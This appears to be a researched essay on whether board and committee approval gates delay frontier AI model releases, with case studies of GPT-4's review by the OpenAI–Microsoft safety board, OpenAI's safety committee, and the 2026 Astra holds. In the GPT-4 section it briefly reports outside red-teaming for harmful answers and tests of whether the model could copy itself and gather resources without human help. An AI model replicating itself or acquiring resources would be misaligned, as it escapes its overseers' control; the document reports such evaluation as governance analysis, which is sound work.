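# Whether board approval gates slow frontier AI model releases

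## What an approval gate is and how it could delay a release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. An approval gate is a rule that a company may not release a model until a named person or body has agreed or has had the chance to object. A board gate gives that power to the company's directors or a committee of them.

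Critics of board gates think they slow releases. They expect a company that needs several parties to agree to lose ground to a founder-controlled lab, an AI developer in which one founder can decide on a release without an independent body's consent. Others think computing power, data and engineering set the pace, and that sign-off rarely determines the release date. It is hard to tell who is right because the time a board spends deciding may not match the delay it causes. A board can take weeks over a decision without moving the release date, or decide in an afternoon after asking for a month of tests.

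### From a trained model to a released one

Developers start with pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor product, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The release lead time is the time from the end of a model's training to its general release, and most of the argument about gates concerns what happens during that time.

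Safety tests take up a good part of the time between training and release, though they often begin during training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, every covered model first goes through automated tests with pass marks that staff set in advance. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can stop there if the results are clearly below the danger thresholds. Otherwise, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, studies in a biology laboratory, or an assessment by outside evaluators. These take much longer than automated tests.

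OpenAI requires a second report for a model that reaches what it calls High capability, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. In this report, staff must describe the safeguards, give evidence that they work, and estimate the risk that remains. The advisory group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak. If they are too weak, engineers must fix the problems that safety tests found, a process called remediation, before the company releases the model. They might train the model to refuse certain requests, build monitors that catch misuse, or restrict who gets access. Then they have to check that the fix worked.

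At the same time, the company can find the serving capacity it needs (the chips and data centres that will answer users' requests) and do the necessary product work, such as building the app, setting prices and writing documentation. Sign-off usually comes at the end. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision.

The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the earliest release date, so shortening any other task does not bring that date forward. If late chips are holding up a release, for example, a faster board review will not make it happen sooner. Companies can rearrange the work to keep safety tasks off the critical path. OpenAI plans to start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding, and it expects most releases to reuse safeguards that earlier releases needed. If that holds, review should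 be slow for the first model to cross a threshold and much quicker for its successors.

### Who holds the gate

Directors control some approval gates, while executives control others. OpenAI gave a committee of its board, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and then inform the board, although in one special case the board must also approve the company's risk report.

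Two companies can also share a gate. OpenAI (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main partner. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold, but the board had no authority over whether to train one.

A government could also run an approval gate, and in 2026 the leading companies disagreed about whether it should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modelled on American aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails the tests. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, included an evaluator without the power to block anything.

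Outsiders cannot always tell who decides whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, gave Meta's framework 25% for how well it explains its governance structure. Meta describes a decision-making process that involves "senior decision-makers", but does not say which bodies take part.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one, and that some suspect formal governance of those internal decisions is largely absent. This matters for speed because a company waiting for permission to release a model may already be using it for its own research. A gate on public release does not restrict that use, whereas a waiting period would bar the company from using a new model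 to build its successors for a fixed time after training.

A gate can require approval or only give a right to object, and the choice affects delay no matter who holds the gate. If approval is required, the release must wait for it, so an absent or undecided director holds up the release. With a right to object, the release goes ahead unless someone objects. A slow director then causes no delay, unless the rule sets aside a period for objections, in which case the delay is at most the length of that period. OpenAI's 2025 framework is close to a right to object, because the chief executive decides and the board may reverse the decision. The company's leaders can also go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework.

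A right to be consulted is weaker still. Variant's *AI Governance*, an investor's essay on how to bind AI companies to their missions, warns against "settling for a say instead of a stop", since a board can listen to the advice and proceed anyway. A right to be consulted should add very little delay, but it gives nobody the power to impose a hold, which is a decision to postpone, restrict or cancel a planned release or training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a large hold in November 2026, when the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

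### Two views of what sets the pace

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook (now Meta), defended founder control in a public exchange reported by Fortune (2015). He argued that a chief executive with more power finds it easier to do what he thinks is right and ignore people who push for short-term gains. A founder who controls the company need not fear being fired over a couple of bad quarters. Zuckerberg was talking about impatient investors, not safety reviewers, and did not claim that boards delay AI models. But his argument applies fairly easily to approval gates, because each extra party whose consent a company needs might be slow or cautious, or might want something else.

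After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tried to speed up the approval of AI products with a "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who review technology for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner. He presumably thought their reviews added time to a release.

A similar concern led Anthropic in early 2026 to drop a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive reasoned that unilateral commitments make little sense while competitors are "blazing ahead". The executive was objecting to promises to stop, not to the number of people who must sign off. But this objection and the one about boards both assume that a company loses ground to its rivals when it spends time on caution.

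The view that factors other than board approval set the pace of releases tends to appear as an explanation for a particular slump or delay, and less often as a general claim about boards. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) pointed to low morale and the loss of researchers, among them Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, who went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic. Google apparently did not lack money, since it was on track to spend $190 billion that year. Quicker approval does not speed up a model's release if the people who would have built it have left.

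OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to securing the computers on which the company trains and tests models. It describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning while engineers did some of that work. It does not describe anyone waiting for a board, but this is the company's own account, and a company with a slow board would have little reason to publicize it.

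Founder control does not guarantee quick decisions. Storyboard18, relaying a Financial Times report, described Zuckerberg as tightly controlling key decisions after a reorganisation of Meta's AI work, which caused tension among the company's leaders. The report gives no figure for lost time, but when one person insists on approving everything, decisions can be delayed while they wait for that person's approval.

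Pichai's fast track is evidence that reviews take time, and the departures from Google are evidence that something else can take longer. Both can be true of the same model, in which case the question is which of the two determined the release date.

### Four sources of delay

A model's release can be delayed by waiting for the approval decision, producing the evidence that approvers want, fixing problems, or causes outside the company.

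Decision latency is only the time between when approvers have what they need and when they decide. An anonymous former Google employee described a fairly pure case in an account that Mammoth Times carried. Staff reviewers of AI products had no deadline unless somebody specified that a team was trying to launch the product, and a request could go to a colleague who was out. Nobody was testing or fixing anything during that time. These reviewers were employees, not directors, but a board that meets once a month could cause the same kind of delay. If the evidence is complete the day after a meeting, the decision has to wait about four weeks for the next one.

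Much of the evidence and remediation work would remain if the company abolished its board gate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to test models before deployment, document the results, and keep a model back while the remaining risk is too high. Even without the board, the law, customers, and executives who do not want to release something dangerous would still give the company reasons to do this work. Delays with outside causes, such as a late delivery of chips or a government order, have nothing to do with directors.

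A board can cause delay in addition to decision latency. Directors may ask for tests that neither the law nor the chief executive would have required, and those tests take time. Measuring this added delay requires knowing what the company would have done without the board, and companies do not publish that.

### A test for the delay

There is a simple way to work out what a gate costs. Let A be the date of approval and R the date on which everything else is ready. The gate's delay is then

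max(0, A − R)

or in words: if approval comes after everything else is ready, the delay is the difference, and if approval comes first, the delay is zero.

Suppose training ends on day 0, safety tests take 30 days, and the board then takes 5 days to decide. Approval comes on day 35. This delays the release only if the rest of the work, in this example preparing serving capacity, is finished before then.

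| Serving capacity ready (R) | Approval (A) | Delay to release | Due to testing | Due to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | Day 35 | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Day 32 | Day 35 | 3 days | 0 days | 3 days |
| Day 20 | Day 35 | 15 days | 10 days | 5 days |

If capacity is ready on day 45, the gate doesn't delay the release, and the board could take another ten days without changing that. If capacity is ready on day 20, the release slips by 15 days. Even if the board decided at once, approval would come on day 30, 10 days after capacity was ready, so testing accounts for 10 days of the delay and the board for 5. In the middle row, where capacity is ready on day 32, the board takes 5 days, but removing its review would save only 3 because the release would then have to wait for chips.

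The split rests on a convention, as an example with remediation shows. Suppose testing reveals a flaw that takes 12 days to fix and recheck. Approval moves to day 47, and a release with capacity ready on day 45 slips by 2 days. The release would have avoided the slip if the board had decided instantly, or if the engineers had worked two days faster. Under this convention, the board's share of the delay is whatever an instant decision would save. That is the right measure of what removing the wait would achieve, but it is not a complete account of who was to blame.

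R is the harder date to find. Companies announce when they release a model, but they don't usually announce when the servers were ready. R also shifts in response to the gate. A product team that expects approval on day 35 has no reason to finish on day 20, so it finishes around day 35. The formula then gives a delay close to zero, even if the team could have been ready two weeks earlier. Release intervals, the times between a company's successive frontier releases, don't solve the problem, because a gate that delays every release by the same amount leaves them unchanged.

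A gate can also delay or prevent a release without anyone using a veto. One Google employee felt that pitching new AI products usually wasn't worth the effort because of "bureaucratic roadblocks", according to Business Insider's *Google employee said pitching new AI products wasn't worth it* (2023), which relayed a report by The Information. A product that nobody proposes has no approval date, so the formula can't calculate a delay for it. Similarly, managers who expect the directors to refuse a frontier model might submit it months later, submit a weaker version, or not ask. The Google example is one employee's impression of a large company's bureaucracy, so it is weak evidence about boards. But the possibility it illustrates makes a board's refusals a poor measure of its influence, because a board that has never refused a model may have changed nothing, or its managers may have learned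 not to submit models it would refuse.

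## GPT-4 and the joint OpenAI–Microsoft safety board, 2022–2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. During those months, OpenAI and Microsoft each needed approval from their joint Deployment Safety Board before deploying a model that powerful. The board probably accounts for very little of the seven months, partly because Microsoft gave GPT-4 to users in India without asking the board.

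### What the panel was

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft that served as an approval gate, not a board of directors. OpenAI's directors were a separate body that could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they had to rely on others, including Altman, to tell them what the panel had decided.

The two companies set up the panel's processes in 2021, according to Microsoft (2023). A model that crossed a capability threshold they had agreed on needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into another product. For the review, staff documented in detail how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks.

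Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product that contained the model. A Microsoft product therefore had to pass two reviews, while OpenAI's own release needed only the joint one.

Neither company named the panel's members or gave a deadline for decisions when it described the panel. Membership and deadlines would both affect how long decisions take. A panel split between two companies with different products to sell might decide more slowly than a few executives who speak every week.

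In October 2023, OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for review by the joint safety board, while Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models. Both statements can be true if the other reviews came after GPT-4's.

### What filled the seven months

| Date | Event | Time before GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | About 7 months |
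| 23 November 2022 | A user complains about Microsoft's test chatbot in India | 111 days |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 104 days |
| Early February 2023 | Microsoft launches its new Bing search engine, with a GPT-4 chatbot, to a limited set of users | About 5 weeks |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI staff attack the launch version of GPT-4 to look for flaws | 4 days |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | – |

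Most of what outsiders know about this period comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law, to try to make GPT-4 give harmful or false answers. They started with an early version that had few safeguards, and OpenAI repeated the testing as it added more. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, also tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably couldn't.

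OpenAI addressed the problems mostly with more training. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to reward better behaviour. It also used a second copy of GPT-4 to grade whether the model refused the right requests, following a rubric written by staff. Other contractors tried to trick the model, and OpenAI trained it on the results. By the end, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, to answer requests for forbidden content.

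OpenAI must still have been improving GPT-4 more than three months after the model's initial training ended. To reduce false statements, it trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, and ChatGPT was not available to the public until 30 November.

OpenAI also says it spent eight months on safety work partly because it worried that releasing GPT-4 would push rivals to rush and cut corners on safety. A company has an obvious interest in describing a long wait as prudence. But if the explanation is even partly true, OpenAI's leaders would have chosen some of the delay without a joint safety board.

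OpenAI was also exploring commercial uses of GPT-4 from the start of the seven months, alongside the safety work. Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* recounts that one customer, the video company Waymark, got access to the model by email in August 2022. OpenAI encouraged Waymark to look for new features and products. It's therefore hard to know when OpenAI would have been ready to sell GPT-4 if the model had needed no fixes.

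Seven months was not obviously too long. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the release, quotes the Alignment Research Center's description of its own testing as "insufficient for many reasons". A stricter panel could have cited that remark to ask for more time.

### How long the panel might have taken

OpenAI's account of the review omits the dates on which the panel received the evidence and made its decision. The max(0, A − R) test can't be applied without the approval date (A) and the date on which everything else was ready (R), and both are missing. There are some indirect clues, though.

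OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 on 10 March, four days before release, which leaves little room for a long wait for the board's approval. If the board wanted results from the launch version before deciding, it had at most four days, or about 2% of the time since training ended. If it accepted results from an earlier version, it may have approved GPT-4 while testing continued, in which case approval was not the last step. However, engineers waiting for an answer can always find more to test, so late testing doesn't prove that testing held up the release.

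Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw said that a body he called a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved the new Bing, which in early 2023 became Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology. If so, reviewers had cleared one use of GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI released the model itself. This evidence is helpful but not decisive, because approving a search chatbot for a limited group of users is different from approving a model for any developer who wants it. It's also odd that Shaw called the body a predecessor, since Microsoft had dated the safety board's processes to 2021.

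Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, said the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, according to a June 2024 New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. He was criticizing OpenAI and had no reason to play down delays for its benefit, though he did want to show that its safeguards were weak.

The panel could still have added work by asking for extra tests or fixes, and preparing its documents took staff time. But OpenAI would probably have done most of the testing and retraining anyway.

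### The test in India

Microsoft tested a chatbot in Bing in India in late 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that a user complained about a chatbot called Sydney on 23 November, months before Sydney became famous for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft did not at first disclose the test, and Semafor criticised this as a failure to follow the company's own transparency principles. A spokesperson later seemed to confirm the early testing to Futurism, but it remained unclear whether the chatbot used GPT-4 and whether the joint panel had agreed to the test.

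Kokotajlo said in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the model Microsoft tested in India was GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft never got the panel's approval. By his account, which was second-hand, the panel learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded to the wider criticism by defending the company's safety record in general terms.

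Later reporting has mostly supported Kokotajlo's account. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by former OpenAI leaders, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

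The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that Microsoft confirmed after the investigation came out that it had tested GPT-4 in India, reversing Shaw's denial. One newspaper's summary would be weak evidence of this by itself, but it agrees with what the Wall Street Journal had found a year earlier.

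It's less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not tell them about the test at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, takes the Wall Street Journal's reporting to show that Altman allowed it. OpenAI may have advised against a proposal and learned only later that Microsoft had gone ahead, but that is a guess.

The panel did not delay Microsoft's test. Some users in India were talking to GPT-4 at least 111 days before OpenAI released it. Critics of approval gates could reply that Microsoft skipped the panel because it expected a slow answer, and that following the rule would have delayed the test. That may be true, but Microsoft might also have expected a refusal, or thought that a small test didn't count as a deployment. The company has not explained why it skipped the panel.

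OpenAI's objections didn't slow the wider launch much either. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building Bing's chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, but Microsoft went ahead.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives these figures in its summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

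The directors did not hear about the Indian test from Altman either. Tasha McCauley, another director, learned of it informally from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", Fortune (2024) reported.

The lack of approval for two enhancements did not have to delay GPT-4, because a company can release a model and add features later. OpenAI's safety report for the March release did not cover image input or custom fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. OpenAI published a separate safety report on image input before adding it to ChatGPT.

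A company can also avoid an approval gate by deciding that it doesn't apply. Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, didn't need the panel's review. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. The blogger thezvi thinks Altman deserved to be fired, but calls the decision to skip review "not crazy" and objects mainly to the alleged lie. A variant of an approved model may well not need a full review, but the people who want to release a model can avoid the delay if they also decide whether it needs review.

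OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without any approval gate. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered. The directors therefore had no chance to object before the release. ChatGPT used an older generation of model than GPT-4, and if GPT-4 was the first deployment eligible for the joint panel, the panel had no say over ChatGPT either. Anthropic had at first decided against releasing its own chatbot, Claude, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

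If Altman released ChatGPT without telling OpenAI's directors, as Toner says, they cannot have set the pace of the company's most important release of that year. Her account doesn't show that asking them would have delayed ChatGPT, since they might have agreed the same day or asked for months of tests. Nor does it establish that Altman broke a rule, since directors don't normally approve every product.

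### What the case can show

GPT-4 needed approval from the joint OpenAI–Microsoft safety board, but there is little reason to think this caused the seven-month wait before its release. The testing and retraining were substantial, OpenAI had its own reasons to go slowly, and some of the work continued almost until the release date. Attributing the wait to the board would require evidence that it was still deciding after the other work was done.

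The case is much weaker as evidence that approval gates cause little delay. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without going through the panel, and a gate that a company can bypass won't delay it much. If Microsoft had had to wait for the panel's decision, the test might have started a few days or months later, or never.

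## OpenAI's board safety committee, 2023 to mid-2026

OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and one of them heard about the GPT-4 test in India from an employee. Since December 2023, the company has had written rules about what its directors can do before a release. They can stop it, but under the 2023 and 2025 frameworks it goes ahead if they say nothing. A 2025 agreement with California is ambiguous about whether a release requires their approval.

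| Date | Step | Who decides on a release | If the directors stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a designee | It goes ahead |
| May 2024 | OpenAI founds the Safety and Security Committee | No change; the committee advises the full board | It goes ahead |
| September 2024 | The committee becomes independent | No stated change, but the committee and board can delay a launch | It apparently goes ahead |
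| April 2025 | Second Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a designee | It goes ahead |
| October 2025 | Agreements with California and Delaware | The committee gets an "effective approval right" | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Refers back to the Preparedness Framework | It goes ahead, if the April 2025 rules still apply |

### Executives decide, directors may object

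OpenAI published its first safety framework a month after its directors fired and then reinstated Sam Altman. Tong reported for Reuters that executives would make the safety decisions and the board could reverse them (*OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*).

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a staff team tested models for four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model acting on its own. The team rated each risk low, medium, high or critical. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the findings and sent recommendations to the chief executive, with a copy to the board. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

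The directors received these documents automatically, along with a monthly report. That was a big improvement on 2022, but OpenAI did not have to wait for their answer. In both of OpenAI's worked examples, the plan proceeds because the board does not overrule it. The framework also set no period for objections. A director worried about a model therefore had to read the reports and persuade the rest of the board before launch day, or try to reverse the release afterward.

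The April 2025 framework kept this division of power but dropped the promise to send documents to the directors without being asked. It gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. The chief executive can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the document doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation practices. OpenAI does commit to sufficient safeguards for its more dangerous models, but the chief executive decides what is sufficient unless the board steps in.

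### A committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The members were four directors and five senior employees, including the chief scientist. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the executive whose decisions it would be reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so it couldn't stop a release by itself.

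The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. The review did not put models on hold. When OpenAI announced the review, it also said it had recently begun training its next frontier model.

The company published the results in September, 111 days after founding the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, stayed. Executives would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a launch. This wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could do so alone.

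OpenAI also planned to have the committee approve a set of success criteria for launches. This could save time, because directors would have less to discuss when a model meets criteria they have already approved. However, under the April 2025 framework, executives decide on both releases and changes to the rules.

heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. They no longer had the chief executive in the room, which is worth something. But they were still responsible for the company as a whole, and may have been reluctant to hold up an important product for long.

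### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its new business structure. Both made the safety committee a condition of not objecting.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit, which controls the new for-profit company. The committee can require further safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

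The committee can therefore impose a hold without showing that a model has failed a test. That could make delays harder to predict, because a product team can't check its model against the judgment of four directors in advance, as it could with a published threshold.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI appears to go further. It commits the nonprofit and the company to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that each major release needs the committee's approval and cannot proceed merely because the committee has not objected. But the current practice, as far as OpenAI had described it, was that the committee could object to a release. The "effective" right may therefore mean that the committee is treated as approving any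 release it does not halt.

The second reading seems more likely. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The contract would presumably settle the question, but the memorandum only requires OpenAI to give it to the attorney general, not to publish it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, doesn't mention an approval right either. For details of how OpenAI decides on releases, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, that appendix only lets the board object. The committee's role in the new framework concerns the rules, not individual models. Staff present important rule changes to the committee "for oversight", and also to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying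 with European rules. A document written for regulators might leave out a private contract, so the omission is only moderate evidence that the committee's approval isn't required.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal or be "just the words on paper". He said he would be more hopeful if Kolter's group could hire staff. Staff would also affect how quickly the committee can work, because without them it has to rely on what the company tells it or wait for the company's employees to answer its questions.

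### What the committee has reviewed

The committee's best-documented review is of o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The committee examined o1's safety test results and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch. According to heise online, this review took place before the release.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September 2024, four days before it announced that the safety committee would become independent. The committee that reviewed o1 was probably still the old one, whose stated job was to advise the board. The review is therefore weak evidence of how the new committee would use its power to delay a launch.

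The dates of the review are not public, but the testing dates give some idea of how long it could have taken. In its safety report on o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) wrote that outside experts had access to versions of the model from early August to mid-September, so testing must have continued until about the day of release. If the committee waited for the final results, it had a few days at most to consider them. It may instead have worked from earlier results while testing continued, as the joint safety board may have done with GPT-4.

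Producing the evidence took longer than a few days. In one test, six biology experts used the model for a week to answer questions about biological threats. In another, 44 experts made 5,575 comparisons between answers from models and from people. The model was rated medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release, so the directors had no breach to object to in that category.

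OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December. According to its safety report (OpenAI, 2024), outside experts and the company's own severe-risk team had tested a nearly finished version. Engineers then improved how well the model followed instructions and formatted its answers, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. This is a simple way to keep testing from delaying a release, because the testers and engineers can work at the same time, but the testers don't examine exactly what the public gets.

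The committee has presumably conducted other reviews. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would receive regular reports on current and future models, and wrote in a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit that it oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). But in describing the committee's powers and work, from its founding to the 2026 framework, the company has not attributed any delay to the committee. Its holds on the Astra models began later, in August 2026.

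Kolter has said little about how the committee uses its power. In late 2025 he told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He would have given that answer either way, so it is hardly evidence of whether the committee has intervened. People watch OpenAI's launches closely enough that a hold of several months would probably have been hard to keep secret, but a hold of a few days could easily have gone unnoticed.

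### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

The company's published documents also suggest that testing became faster. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Outside experts started testing GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but had only about six weeks with o1-preview. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI did much of GPT-4's safety training during those seven months, but the difference is large.

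OpenAI's testing got shorter during a period in which its directors gained formal powers over releases. Automation, corner-cutting or both could explain the shorter testing. The committee evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from speeding up. Critics of board gates could answer that OpenAI would have moved even faster without the committee, and nothing in the public record rules that out.

OpenAI also reduced its testing requirements. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead address that risk through its terms of use and by monitoring users. One outside safety researcher found this reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before a release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring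 safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training).

Some models avoid much of the process. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and the company's executives appoint that group's members. The directors can ask for information about any release, but only if they know there is a reason to ask.

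### If a rival releases first

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but no comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that this showed the company's safety promises were not "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

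The clause has more conditions than these reactions suggest. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meeting these conditions would take some time, but it could be much quicker than building the original safeguards. The clause could therefore bring forward a release held up by remediation.

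OpenAI has given itself a way to respond when a less careful competitor gets ahead, which weakens the argument that caution must make it fall behind. The state agreements still let the safety committee insist on the original safeguards, even if the revised thresholds would permit release, and bar its members from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide.

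## OpenAI's held-back Astra models, August to November 2026

Astra is OpenAI's most capable family of models. In August 2026 the company delayed the first of them, GPT-6 Astra, and in September it cancelled the next, GPT-6.1 Astra, days or weeks before the planned launch. It also paused some of its training around the same times. OpenAI's two long accounts of the August holds don't mention the board or its safety committee, and the head of safety systems publicly explained the September cancellation. Most of the lost time seems to have gone into testing and fixing models.

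| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached its highest danger threshold for hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra has reached the threshold and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
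| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, at first to selected organisations |
| 21–27 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The August holds

OpenAI calls its highest danger threshold Critical. For example, a model reaches this threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

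OpenAI had been testing Astra for only a few days when it published a preliminary result on 7 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. "We cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time," OpenAI wrote. It promised to test the model further before any release and to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

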